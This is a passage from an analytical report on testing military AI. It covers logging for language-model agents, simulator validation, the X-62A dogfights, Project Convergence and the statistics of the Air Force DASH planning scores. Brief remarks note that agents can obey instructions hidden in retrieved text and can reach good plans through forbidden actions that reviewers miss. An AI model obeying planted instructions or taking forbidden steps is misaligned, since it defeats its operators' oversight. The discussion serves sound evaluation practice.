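The manual has a large gap because it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would not have covered Hamilton's drone, and it does not cover a planning assistant built on a language model, although the general instruction still applies to such systems when the department acquires them. A separate guidebook for earlier, developmental tests had a similar gap when Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented it in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. They listed both subjects as new material for a planned second edition.

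The manual was still in force in July 2026. It appears without amendment in the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list whose latest entry dates from 10 July. But in January the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that names test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board could therefore exempt a programme from much of the manual without amending it, so readers cannot tell from the list alone whether a particular programme followed the rules.

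The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because troops learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified. Automation could speed up record-keeping. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon sought a standard system for testing any contractor's AI under simulated stress and network failures in a "controlled, reproducible environment".

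### Why language models and agents are harder to record

Many language models run on the developer's computers, so testers who use them over a network don't have the model file and cannot calculate its hash. The developer may also change the model without changing its name. The tester can record the most specific version label available, the time of each request, and every prompt and reply. The saved replies may be the only lasting evidence, since a rerun a month later could involve a different model. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A version label that the developer reuses for different models would satisfy that rule without identifying which one was used.

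A fixed model can give different answers to the same prompt, even under settings that users expect to remove chance. The variation is greater with agents, which work through many steps and use tools such as databases. Richard and colleagues therefore argue for testing the whole sequence of steps, or trajectory, because a small early difference can change the steps that follow. In one of their scenarios, two military staffs give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, which take different amounts of time to produce, although neither staff has made a mistake. A claim about the agent, rather than about a single plan, therefore requires many runs and a report of how much they varied.

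Tools make an agent's inputs hard to determine. An agent that monitors shipping may decide which sensors to consult. If it consults different ones in fog, a tester cannot easily tell whether the fog or the change of sensors caused a worse result. Retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions that the agent obeys. The record should therefore list the available tools and include a copy of everything the agent retrieved, because the original page or database may have changed by the time anyone checks.

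Because an agent's memory can change its behaviour even when its version stays the same, testers should save a copy of the memory before each run and state whether they reset it. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a picture of events at sea as one officer takes over from another. It passes on its own guesses together with real observations, and those guesses affect what it does next. If testers don't record resets, a team can present a freshly reset agent's score as that of an agent that has been in service for six months.

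All this produces more text than people can comfortably read. If 200 runs take 300 steps each and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each step, reading everything takes 500 hours. A team may reasonably read a sample or have another AI model search the transcripts, but it should record which method it used. If it checked only the final plans, it would miss an agent that reached a good plan through a forbidden action, and could truthfully report that it "found no unsafe actions" without having checked the steps where they occurred.

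### A sample record

An invented team testing an invented drone might fill in a page like this one.

| Stage | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Question | How often does the drone mark an inflatable decoy as a real launcher? |
| | Intended use | Deciding whether to begin test flights; not for predicting combat performance |
| | Scenario | Daylight, light woodland, one launcher and one decoy; haze in half of the runs |
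| | Scoring rule | One error for each mission in which the drone marks the decoy at any time |
| | Runs for record | 400, with seeds 1001–1400; the 60 earlier practice runs do not count |
| | Stopping rule | Stop after 400 runs, whatever the results; do not replace aborted runs |
| | Plan signed | 2 March 2026, J. Harding, test lead |
| During | Drone software | Version 2.3, file hash in log; best of five training runs on validation images |
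| | Prompts or reward function | None; the software learned from labelled images |
| | Independence | Developer has not seen this terrain or this decoy |
| | Simulator | Build 14.1, settings file attached; validation report covers daylight only |
| | Human interventions | Technicians restarted the simulator after each of 11 crashes; nobody steered the drone |
| | Logs | All images, marks and flight paths for all 460 runs, practice included |
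| After | Runs | 400 started, 389 completed, 11 aborted through simulator crashes |
| | Result | 31 errors in 389 completed missions (8.0%); 10.5% of all 400 if every aborted run had been an error |
| | Departure from plan | A settings mistake put haze in 140 runs instead of 200; test lead signed the change on 10 March |
| | Effect of departure | Errors in 12.5% of hazy missions and 5.5% of clear ones; the planned mix would give about 9% |
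| | Unexpected behaviour | In six missions the drone reported the decoy as two separate launchers |
| | Analysis code | Version 1.2, attached; counts missions, not images |
| | Results signed | 16 March 2026, J. Harding, test lead; P. Lund, analyst independent of the developer |

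## How is a simulation shown to match the real system?

A complete run log can show that a drone marked an inflatable decoy as a missile launcher in 8% of its simulated missions, but not that it would do the same over a real wood, because the simulated trees, haze and decoy were only as realistic as the programmers made them. To find out whether the result holds outside the simulation, somebody has to compare the simulator with real conditions.

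In the United States, two Department of Defense (DoD) documents govern this work. Instruction 5000.61, which the department reissued in September 2024, covers every simulation that supports the department's decisions. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.102), which took effect in December 2024, adds detailed rules for simulations whose results replace live data that an official test would otherwise need.

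### Verification, validation and accreditation

Suppose the designers of a drone simulator specify that haze limits the camera's view to 5 kilometres. Verification would catch a coding error, such as typing 50 instead of 5. Validation would catch a mistake in the specification itself, such as using a formula for sea mist to model desert dust. In accreditation, officials decide whether the remaining mismatches with the real system matter for the simulator's purpose.

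Before validation begins, the officials who will decide whether to accredit the simulator write down how closely it has to match reality. For the drone, they might require the simulated error rate to be within 3 percentage points of the live rate, in both clear and hazy weather. If they set the limit after seeing a gap of 5 points, they might be tempted to choose 6.

A Pentagon standard, MIL-STD-3022, provides templates for the four documents that record the process. For an operational test, the work divides like this.

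| Document | Who is responsible | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation plan | Operational test agency | The intended use, the criteria for acceptance and how much uncertainty is tolerable |
| Verification and validation plan | Manager of the simulation | What to compare, under which conditions, and which live data to collect |
| Verification and validation report | Manager of the simulation | The comparisons, with the simulation's assumptions, limits and uncertainty |
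| Accreditation report | Operational test agency | The decision, its reasons and the use it covers |

The instruction directs staff to use the templates as far as practicable, but the manual requires the verification and validation plan to follow the standard's outline.

The programme manager, who is under pressure to keep to the schedule, must find the resources for collecting live data and also appoints the expert who leads the simulation working group. The test agency that accredits the simulation provides a useful check because it is outside the programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether the simulation portrays foreign forces accurately, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain. A company that simulates its drone hunting a foreign launcher may therefore depend on intelligence it cannot verify for itself.

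### Accreditation covers one use

A simulator is accredited for a specific intended use, so the statement "We used an accredited simulator" is incomplete unless it names that use. Under the instruction, a description of the use has three parts: the kind of problem, how people will apply the simulation, and the kind of output they will take from it. For the drone, the problem might be whether to begin test flights. The team would apply the simulation by running the drone's real recognition software in randomly varied weather, and the output would be an error rate per mission.

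If a team wants to reuse a simulator that someone else has validated, the manual requires a new review of whether it suits the new purpose. Accreditation also doesn't carry over automatically when programmers connect two simulators. Suppose one gives the drone's height above sea level and the other expects its height above the ground. Over a plateau 800 metres high, the second simulator will place the drone 800 metres too high, although each program is correct on its own. The manual therefore requires a check of the connections as well as the individual simulators.

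The instruction lets teams adjust their effort to the risk, so they can check a simulation that schedules engine maintenance less thoroughly than one that supports a decision to field a weapon. The manual's detailed rules don't apply to research contests, trade-show demonstrations or most of the other events from which the public learns about military AI, but they are still a good guide to what those events leave out.

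### How to compare a simulator with reality

The team first has to decide what it will measure in both the simulator and the real world. The manual calls these measurements response variables. The share of launchers found is one possible measure, but it can match by accident. If the simulated drone misses 20% of launchers because of haze, and the real drone misses 20% because of trees, the shares match even though the simulator is wrong. Measuring the distance at which the drone first recognises each launcher would make such a coincidence less likely.

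The team must also list the conditions it will vary, such as haze, tree cover and the height of the sun, and any important ones it will not vary. Otherwise readers cannot tell in which conditions the simulator is valid. Three conditions with three settings each make 27 combinations, and few programmes can fly each one many times. The manual recommends statistical designs that spread a limited number of tests across the whole range of conditions.

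Live tests must be compared with simulated missions run under the same conditions. If the real drone flies at noon over a launcher in the open, the team should compare its results with simulated missions that match that time and setting. If the team used an average over all weather and terrain instead, it couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the simulator's mistakes or from one set of missions being harder.

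The manual also forbids teams from validating a simulation with data they used to create, fit or train it. If a simulator has enough adjustable settings, engineers can make it reproduce ten recorded flights even if it doesn't model the aircraft accurately. It may then get an eleventh flight badly wrong.

This rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because teams using the manual are also meant to improve their simulators with each new batch of flight data. They can do both if they predict the result of a flight, make the flight, compare the result with the prediction and only then adjust the simulator. The comparison is a fair test of the old version, but the adjusted version must be tested on new flights.

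The team has to justify the number of live missions in advance. Suppose the simulator predicts an 8% error rate, and the drone makes seven errors in 50 live missions, or 14%. This is only weak evidence of a mismatch, because even if the simulator were perfectly accurate, there would be about a one in ten chance of seven or more errors. If the true live rate is 14%, the team would need roughly 150 missions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

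Some conditions will have no live data. The manual tells teams to plan their tests to minimize extrapolation and warns that missing data may rule out accreditation for those conditions. In place of live data, it allows laboratory tests of individual parts of the system, comparison with a more detailed simulator, expert review, or well-established physics. Physics can predict how much less light reaches a camera at dusk, but not how the darker image will affect the drone's recognition software.

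Finally, every report on the simulation must state its uncertainty, assumptions, capabilities and limits, and identify the live data used to validate it. The validation and accreditation reports must also explain how much the uncertainty matters for the intended use. If the drone's error rate is 8%, an uncertainty of 5 percentage points is tolerable when any rate below 30% justifies a test flight, but not when the limit is 10%.

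### The error that more runs cannot reduce

The manual distinguishes statistical error, which comes from chance, from systematic error, which is a constant mistake in the simulation or the measurements. As an example of systematic error, suppose the drone marks the decoy in 14% of real missions but 8% of simulated ones, because the programmers gave the decoy unnaturally smooth sides that make it easy to tell from a launcher.

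| Simulated missions | Typical random error around 8% | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 1.4 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.27 points | 6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 6 points |

Running a hundred times as many simulated missions cuts the random error to a tenth but doesn't reduce the systematic error, so a million missions in an inaccurate simulation produce a precise wrong answer. Readers need a comparison with live data to judge whether the simulation matches the real system, however many missions were run.

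The manual requires estimates of both kinds of error even where no live comparison is possible. One method is to vary the uncertain assumptions. If plausible changes to the decoy's surface produce error rates from 6% to 15%, the team should report that range instead of a single figure of 8%. The range will still be too narrow if the main error lies in something nobody thought to vary.

### Why learning systems strain the method

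A flight simulator might be accurate for ordinary turns but contain a programming mistake that lets the aircraft make one extremely tight turn without losing speed. Human test pilots may never notice, since they would not try such a turn in a real aircraft. A program that learns by trial and error may attempt millions of manoeuvres, and once it finds this turn, it will use it constantly because it wins fights. A simulator that is accurate in 99.9% of the situations human pilots enter could therefore be wrong in most of the situations the program enters.

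To guard against a program learning to exploit errors in the simulator, a team can log the manoeuvres the program uses most often and fly them on a real aircraft, or at least in a second simulator that other engineers built independently. It can also vary the simulator's settings during training, so that the program cannot rely on one exact value for drag or engine power. Varying the settings won't remove a mistake that every version of the simulator shares.

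Retraining makes the problem worse, because a new version of the program may use different manoeuvres. Live data that covered everything the old version did could miss the manoeuvre the new version uses most often, even though the simulator has not changed.

For image recognition, validation in two settings is weaker evidence about the settings between them than it is for most hardware. If a metal bracket holds at 20°C and at 40°C, engineers have good reason to expect it to hold at 30°C. But a neural network that recognises a launcher in morning and evening light may still miss it at noon, when short shadows change its outline.

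### From a virtual dogfight to a real aircraft

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had built programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat with guns. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, and won 5–0.

Luck is unlikely to explain why the program won all five fights, since it would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of doing so against an equally good opponent. Systematic error is a better reason to doubt the result, and running more fights in the same simulator would not have reduced it.

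The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and movement at every moment, whereas a pilot in a real dogfight has to keep sight of an aircraft that can disappear into the sun or behind the pilot's own seat. It also simplified the gun by applying damage whenever an aircraft was within range and inside a narrow cone ahead of its opponent's nose.

The rules also suited the program, which was very good at head-on gun attacks. Air Force training rules forbid these attacks because the aircraft could collide, so the human pilot had spent years learning not to make them. A collision in the simulator would have hurt no one and damaged nothing. The score showed that a program could outfly a skilled pilot in that simulator under those rules, which was a real achievement in 2020, but not that it could do so in an aircraft.

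DARPA then tested that in flight. In December 2022, AI programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, at first against simulated opponents. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which he said were to be expected. A validation report would need to specify which measurements differed, by how much and under what conditions.

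In April 2024, DARPA announced that the X-62A, flown by AI, had dogfought a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots did not need to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is strong evidence that the AI can control the aircraft safely close to another fighter, but DARPA did not disclose who won, so the result cannot be used to judge whether the AI or the human pilot is better at combat.

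Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of about 4,800 per flight, so the flights tested a series of versions. The engineers seem to have corrected the system quickly as they learned from flying it. The number of changed lines isn't a measure of how inaccurate the simulator was, because some changes may have concerned safety checks or connections to the aircraft.

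When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024, the Associated Press reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots after about two dozen flights. Nobody outside the programme can tell how much that means without knowing the number of fights, the starting positions and the information each side received. The Associated Press also described engineers feeding flight data back into the simulator so that the AI could learn from it. This is good engineering, but under the rule in Manual 5000.102 they could not then use the same flights to validate the improved simulator.

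DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, concerns fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. The simulator must reproduce radar and other sensors, including their errors, so assuming perfect information would distort the results even more. One of the programme's two research goals is to build fast simulation models that include an estimate of uncertainty and improve as new data come in. If DARPA publishes those estimates with its combat results, outsiders will be able to judge the results far better than they could judge the 5–0 score.

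### Project Convergence at Fort Irwin

Project Convergence Capstone 6, the US Army's largest recent experiment with AI, used real equipment in the field, but much of its evidence was hard to interpret. It took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. The 4th Infantry Division fought an Army unit that plays the enemy. According to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, the unit represented China's army. The division used a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which collects battlefield information and uses AI to help commanders make decisions.

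The U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026) described the event's central aim as "continued validation" of NGC2. Under Instruction 5000.61, validation compares a simulation with reality and may show that they don't match. The Army used the word more loosely, to mean testing the system itself, and "continued" implies that earlier trials had gone well. The wording matters because the Army expected the results to directly inform its purchases.

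Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) called the event a "technology testing simulation". It was mostly a live exercise with thousands of soldiers, but it had a large simulated part. Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026) describes how a team of more than 100 people linked the live units to human-operated simulators and computer-generated forces. The computers simulated neighbouring divisions and additional enemies. Most importantly, they produced the messages that such units would send, and the team could adjust this traffic to vary the strain on the network.

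That is a sensible use of simulation, because to test whether a network can carry the traffic of several divisions, the Army needs realistic messages in realistic numbers, and the simulated soldiers behind them hardly matter. The same simulation would be weak evidence about how NGC2 copes when the network fails. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the team, said the Army was still improving its simulation of failing and intermittent connections. He hoped to have a fuller model of "non-kinetic effects", which include jamming and cyberattacks, for the next experiment.

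Some connections failed in the desert anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported the problems in October, and *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, retold its report in detail. In temperatures near 110°F (43°C), servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. Drones lost their signal behind mountains. Five small drones flying as a group had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials had entered the same airspace, so the officials missed the demonstration.

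Much of this was already public. Army leaders had acknowledged the heat to reporters in late July, and DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) described overheating and lost connections in August. The accounts differ most on what the drones could do and why they fell short.

| Subject | Company's account | What soldiers or reporters described | Why the difference is hard to resolve |
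|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Anduril had tested its drone in hot and cold conditions | Strong sun forced the drone to land | The published accounts give no test temperatures, sunlight or flight times |
| Range | Anduril lists more than 12 miles for its Bolt-M drone | One operator had flown it less than half that distance | Soldiers kept flights short partly because they shared the airspace |
| Launch time | Theiss UAV Solutions says its drone usually takes off within 3 minutes | One took 10 minutes after its battery had charged | The drones were over three years old, and training may have been lacking |
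| Network | Anduril says the Bolt-M was connected to the NGC2 system | No soldier whom DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones were connected | Some soldiers did not know whether theirs was |

A test in one setting may reveal little about performance in another, as the case of Anduril's drone shows. A chamber heated to 43°C reproduces the air temperature of the Mojave, but not necessarily the direct sun, the dust or the heat of the rocks. The short flights are weaker evidence against the company, because nobody tried to fly the drone its advertised 12 miles and so they don't show whether it could.

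According to 凤凰网, the Army's press material had promised reporters a close look at its "AI-enabled battlefield", but they saw soldiers flying drones by hand, without AI and for at most half the drones' maximum flight time. DefenseScoop, however, reported that some drones could track targets automatically and that one operator could control three at once. The two accounts may describe different drones or different days. Flights without AI can test batteries and radios, but not how well the AI works.

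The exercise was more realistic in one respect than many company demonstrations. The 4th Infantry Division kept the manufacturers out of the training area, so soldiers had to manage without their help. But this also meant that nobody from the companies could immediately determine whether a failure came from the drone, the radio or an operator with little training. A spokesman for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, complained that the company had very little time to train the soldiers.

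The drone failures also don't settle whether NGC2 itself worked, although hot servers and antennas clearly affected it. At the end of July, the U.S. Army press release *Army leaders* reported that the system was "ready to scale" and quoted the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, who called NGC2 "functional but not optimized". Nearly $4 billion for further development depended on the next year's budget (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 11 August, the Army's test command was still working on its results and had nothing to share, so the verdict became public before any of the measurements.

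A claim about planning speed had a similar gap. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presented COA-GPT, an experimental AI planner at the exercise, as a way to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds". The article doesn't give the number of plans or compare the planner with human staff. According to 凤凰网, an officer at Fort Irwin gave a specific figure for a different technology, saying that new data-sharing tools had cut the time needed to plan a mission and pass on the orders by two thirds. A planner that drafts a plan in seconds might save much less time overall than its drafting speed suggests if officers still need hours to check the plan.

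The exercise could nevertheless help correct future simulations, since Manual 5000.102 allows the use of live data from relevant experiments and training. To validate a simulation of an overheating drone, engineers would need the air temperature, sunlight, time in the air and battery temperature for each flight. Evaluators collected digital measurements of this kind from NGC2, but for lessons such as how to handle an overheating drone, observers wrote down what soldiers told them. From those notes, a programmer could tell that a simulator without heat is missing something important, but not how many minutes to take off each flight.

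## What do published scores of AI against military staff establish?

The Army promoted an AI planner at Fort Irwin that drafts plans in seconds, but did not report the number of plans or a human score for comparison. In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas in which AI tools and military staff worked on the same kinds of problem, and it released figures for both. In the last experiment, 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of those made by people.

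The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software companies and a team of Air Force programmers had about two weeks to build tools for one small part of planning a battle. The human scores came from air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat.

### A second attempt is easier

In DASH-1, in April 2025, AI tools recommended actions a crew could take on the battlefield, such as a strike or a resupply. In an official press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that battle managers first worked through a simulated battle without AI, then a "similar but not identical" one with it. With the tools, their average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people had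 alone.

Since the crews always fought without AI first, the gain includes whatever they learned from that battle. If practice alone would have halved their time, the tools account for a 3.5-fold gain. The organisers could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with AI.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the tools also made about three times as many errors. For example, if people get two of ten answers wrong, a tool with the same error rate that gives thirty answers gets 24 right and six wrong, and somebody has to find those six. The press gave the speed more attention than the caveats. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* put the speed gain in its headline and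 mentioned further down that the figures came from an "initial analysis".

### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran it, gave the best-known figures that September. He said people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. The time needed to produce a set of plans fell by a smaller factor, 120.

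Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, gave a much smaller number. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, he said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. His figure may include the time people spent reading the plans and choosing one, which would mean the whole process fell from 16 minutes to about one. That would make it the more useful figure, since checking time counts here as it did for the Army's planner.

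Ohlund also reported a thirty-fold increase in the number of solutions, and said that two companies' tools had each produced more than 6,000 in an hour. If both statements describe the same hour, people produced about 200 solutions in that time. At the rate Claude reported, three every 16 minutes, a single crew would have needed almost 18 hours to produce that many. The two officers were probably counting different things, or different numbers of crews.

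Henley and Claude also seemed to disagree about quality. In the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". A few days later, Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted Claude's measured tone with the release's enthusiasm.

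Both statements can be true, because people also make plans that don't work. Henley gave one clue to how often the software failed. One company's tool made valid recommendations 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm was projected to raise that to more than 90%. Suppose 30% of plans fail whether people or software write them. Then about one of three human plans would fail, as would three of ten AI plans and 1,800 of 6,000. "On par" describes this rate, while Claude's point was about someone who has to pick a plan that works.

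The errors were also hard to spot. Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target on a cloudy day. If an expert needs two minutes to check each plan for such mistakes, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three of their own. If the software can put its best plans at the top, as Ohlund said it could, the expert might check only the first three, in six minutes. The benefit depends heavily on how often the top-ranked plans are viable, and the Air Force did not publish that rate.

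DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of the event, where companies tried out their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers, who told them what to improve. Some companies ran through the simulation while airmen explained the problem to them. Working this closely is a good way to write useful software, but a convincing score would need problems the developers haven't seen, like those in the Pentagon's independent test sets.

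### Six thousand answers to twenty problems

The 6,000 solutions provide less evidence than 6,000 independent results would, because they cover only about 20 problems, roughly 300 solutions for each, and solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if the tool doesn't account for the cloud over one target, every plan that uses an infrared weapon against that target fails for the same reason.

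Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per problem. ρ (rho) measures how closely the scores of answers to the same problem are related, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if all answers to a problem get the same score. The Air Force has not published a value of ρ for DASH-2. With 300 answers per problem and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so the 6,000 answers carry as much information as about 194 independent ones.

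| Assumed correlation between answers to the same problem | Independent answers that 6,000 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1 | about 194 |
| 0.5 | about 40 |
| 1 | 20 |

If 90% of the answers were valid, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points with 6,000 independent answers, but about 4 points with 194. Generating more answers to the same 20 problems would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1, even a million would be equivalent to no more than 200 independent ones. Spreading the original 6,000 over 60 problems would make them equivalent to about 550. The total of 6,000 is good evidence that the software can produce many answers, but only weak evidence of how often they are valid.

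### How much luck could there be in 97%?

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to generate complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official release of January 2026, quotes Ohlund's results. The machines' recommendations were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", while people typically took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's recommendations, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the options people produced.

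Even the speed is a little unclear. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves just under two minutes, but Ohlund also said the tools generated plans in less than one minute, a cut of about 95%. "Up to" also means the 90% was the best case.

For the quality scores, the release omitted almost everything that a statistician would want to know:

- how many plans the Air Force graded, and for how many problems
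- who graded them, and what made a plan "viable and tactically valid"
- whether the graders knew which plans came from software
- how the other tools scored

The definition matters because few plans are simply right or wrong. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. One grader might pass such an unfinished plan and another fail it. Graders who know a plan came from a machine may also mark it too harshly or too kindly, depending on what they expect of AI. To prevent this, the organisers would have had to put all the plans into one format before grading, because graders could otherwise tell a tidy computer printout from a plan written in a hurry.

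Readers can work out minimum sample sizes from the percentages. If 97% is a simple share of plans, rounded to the nearest whole percent, the Air Force graded at least 29 plans from the best tool, because no smaller number can give that result (28 out of 29 is 96.6%). By the same reasoning, it graded at least 21 human plans.

Suppose that 29 of 30 plans were viable. To allow for luck, statisticians calculate a 95% interval, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. The simplest textbook method fails here, since it gives a range from 90% to an impossible 103%. Wilson's method works better for small samples and scores near 100%. If p is the observed share, n the number of plans and z = 1.96, the limits are

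(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 29 out of 30, this gives about 83% to 99%. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples. All the sample sizes are assumed, as is the independence of the plans.

| Plans graded | Viable plans | 95% interval for the true viable share | Highest hallucination rate compatible with seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 | 83–99% | about 10% |
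| 100 | 97 | 92–99% | about 3% |
| 300 | 291 | 94–98% | about 1% |

Luck still doesn't explain the gap between software and people well. If 12 of 25 human plans were viable, the interval for people is 30% to about 67%, well below the interval for the best tool. The evidence would be weaker if those plans came from a few problems, as in DASH-2, but the gap is still large.

### The best of six

The 97% is the best tool's score, and the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by luck. If six equally good tools would each produce viable plans 80% of the time in the long run, and each were tested on 30 plans, the highest score would average about 89%. A press release that reported only that score would overstate the tool's long-run rate by about nine points on average. Counting the Air Force's own team as a seventh entrant makes almost no difference to this result.

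If six tools each had a true rate of 80%, the chance that at least one would score 29 or more out of 30 (97%) would be only about 6%. If all six had a true rate of 90%, the chance would be about 70%. So the winner could easily be a 90% tool that got lucky, but it could also really be better than its rivals. The other five scores would help to tell which. If they were around 90%, luck probably contributed to the win, whereas if they were around 60%, the winner was almost certainly better.

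But selecting the best score can't explain why the software beat people. If six crews each had a true rate of 48%, the highest score among them on 30 plans would average about 60%, far below 97%.

The Air Force can reasonably focus on the best tool, since it doesn't have to buy the others, but it would need to test that tool again on new problems. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that his staff and the Air Force's research laboratory had picked the companies whose proposals showed the best understanding of the problem, so the entrants' scores aren't a guide to what an average AI planning tool can do.

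### No hallucinations observed

Ohlund also said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations during the experiment". A hallucination is usually something an AI has made up, such as a missile that appears nowhere in its briefing.

The true hallucination rate could still be well above zero, as with a drone that completes a few missions without a mistake. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. For 30 plans, that is 10%. At that rate, the sample would have only a 4% chance of containing no hallucinations (0.9³⁰).

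The organisers said they monitored outputs throughout the experiment, so they may have looked at far more than 30 plans. With 3,000 independent plans, the limit would be 0.1%. But the rule also assumes that reviewers notice every hallucination, and an invented figure for a missile's range is easy to miss among dozens of real ones. If reviewers catch only half of the hallucinations, the limit doubles.

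Henley's release defined hallucinations more broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition, an unworkable plan could count as a hallucination, and even the best tool produced a few unworkable plans. Ohlund must have used a narrower definition, and readers can learn little from his result until they know what that definition was.

DASH-3 also leaves open whether the companies had fixed the problem behind Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2, which involved cloud. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. A closed airfield does not test whether a tool accounts for the fact that clouds can blind an infrared weapon. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that weather data was a key focus of DASH-3, but Ohlund said in the release that weather "wasn't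 a primary focus".

### Was it a fair contest?

Ohlund himself gave the best reasons for doubting the 48%, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the battle managers problems outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but some problems concerned a drifting Navy vessel or a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The battle managers had an hour, and the organisers kept them under pressure.

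People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. According to Ohlund, the company behind the 97% had also "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that its software could use them.

| Condition in DASH-3 | Likely effect on the scores | Extra test that would measure the effect |
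|---|---|---|
| Problems from outside air operations | Lowers the human score | Add naval, space and cyber specialists to some crews |
| One hour, under deliberate stress | Lowers the human score | Give some crews a whole day |
| Unclassified stand-in data | Lowers the human score, since crews know the real systems | Repeat the contest on a classified network |
| Briefing reformatted by one company | Raises that tool's score | Give people the reformatted version, or the tool the original |

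Even under these conditions, the experiment is fair for some purposes. In a real war, air crews might well face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, and software that does not panic or forget would be a great help. The AI tools had no military education either, as Breaking Defense pointed out. But the 48% measures how this mix of people coped with unfamiliar problems under stress. It would be a mistake to quote it as the success rate of military planners, especially since officials had described the errors of software and people as about equal in the two earlier sprints.

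A comparison of speed should also include the company's preparation time. If reformatting the briefing took 40 hours and the tool then saved 18 minutes per plan, the time saved would match the preparation time after about 133 plans. That is fine if the data stay the same for months, but less impressive if the weapons tables change every day.

The release gave no viability score for a crew working with the best tool, which is the comparison that matters most. Air Force officials say that people will always make the final decision, so the service would use people and software together. Such a crew might catch the 3% of the tool's plans that are bad, or it might approve them, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

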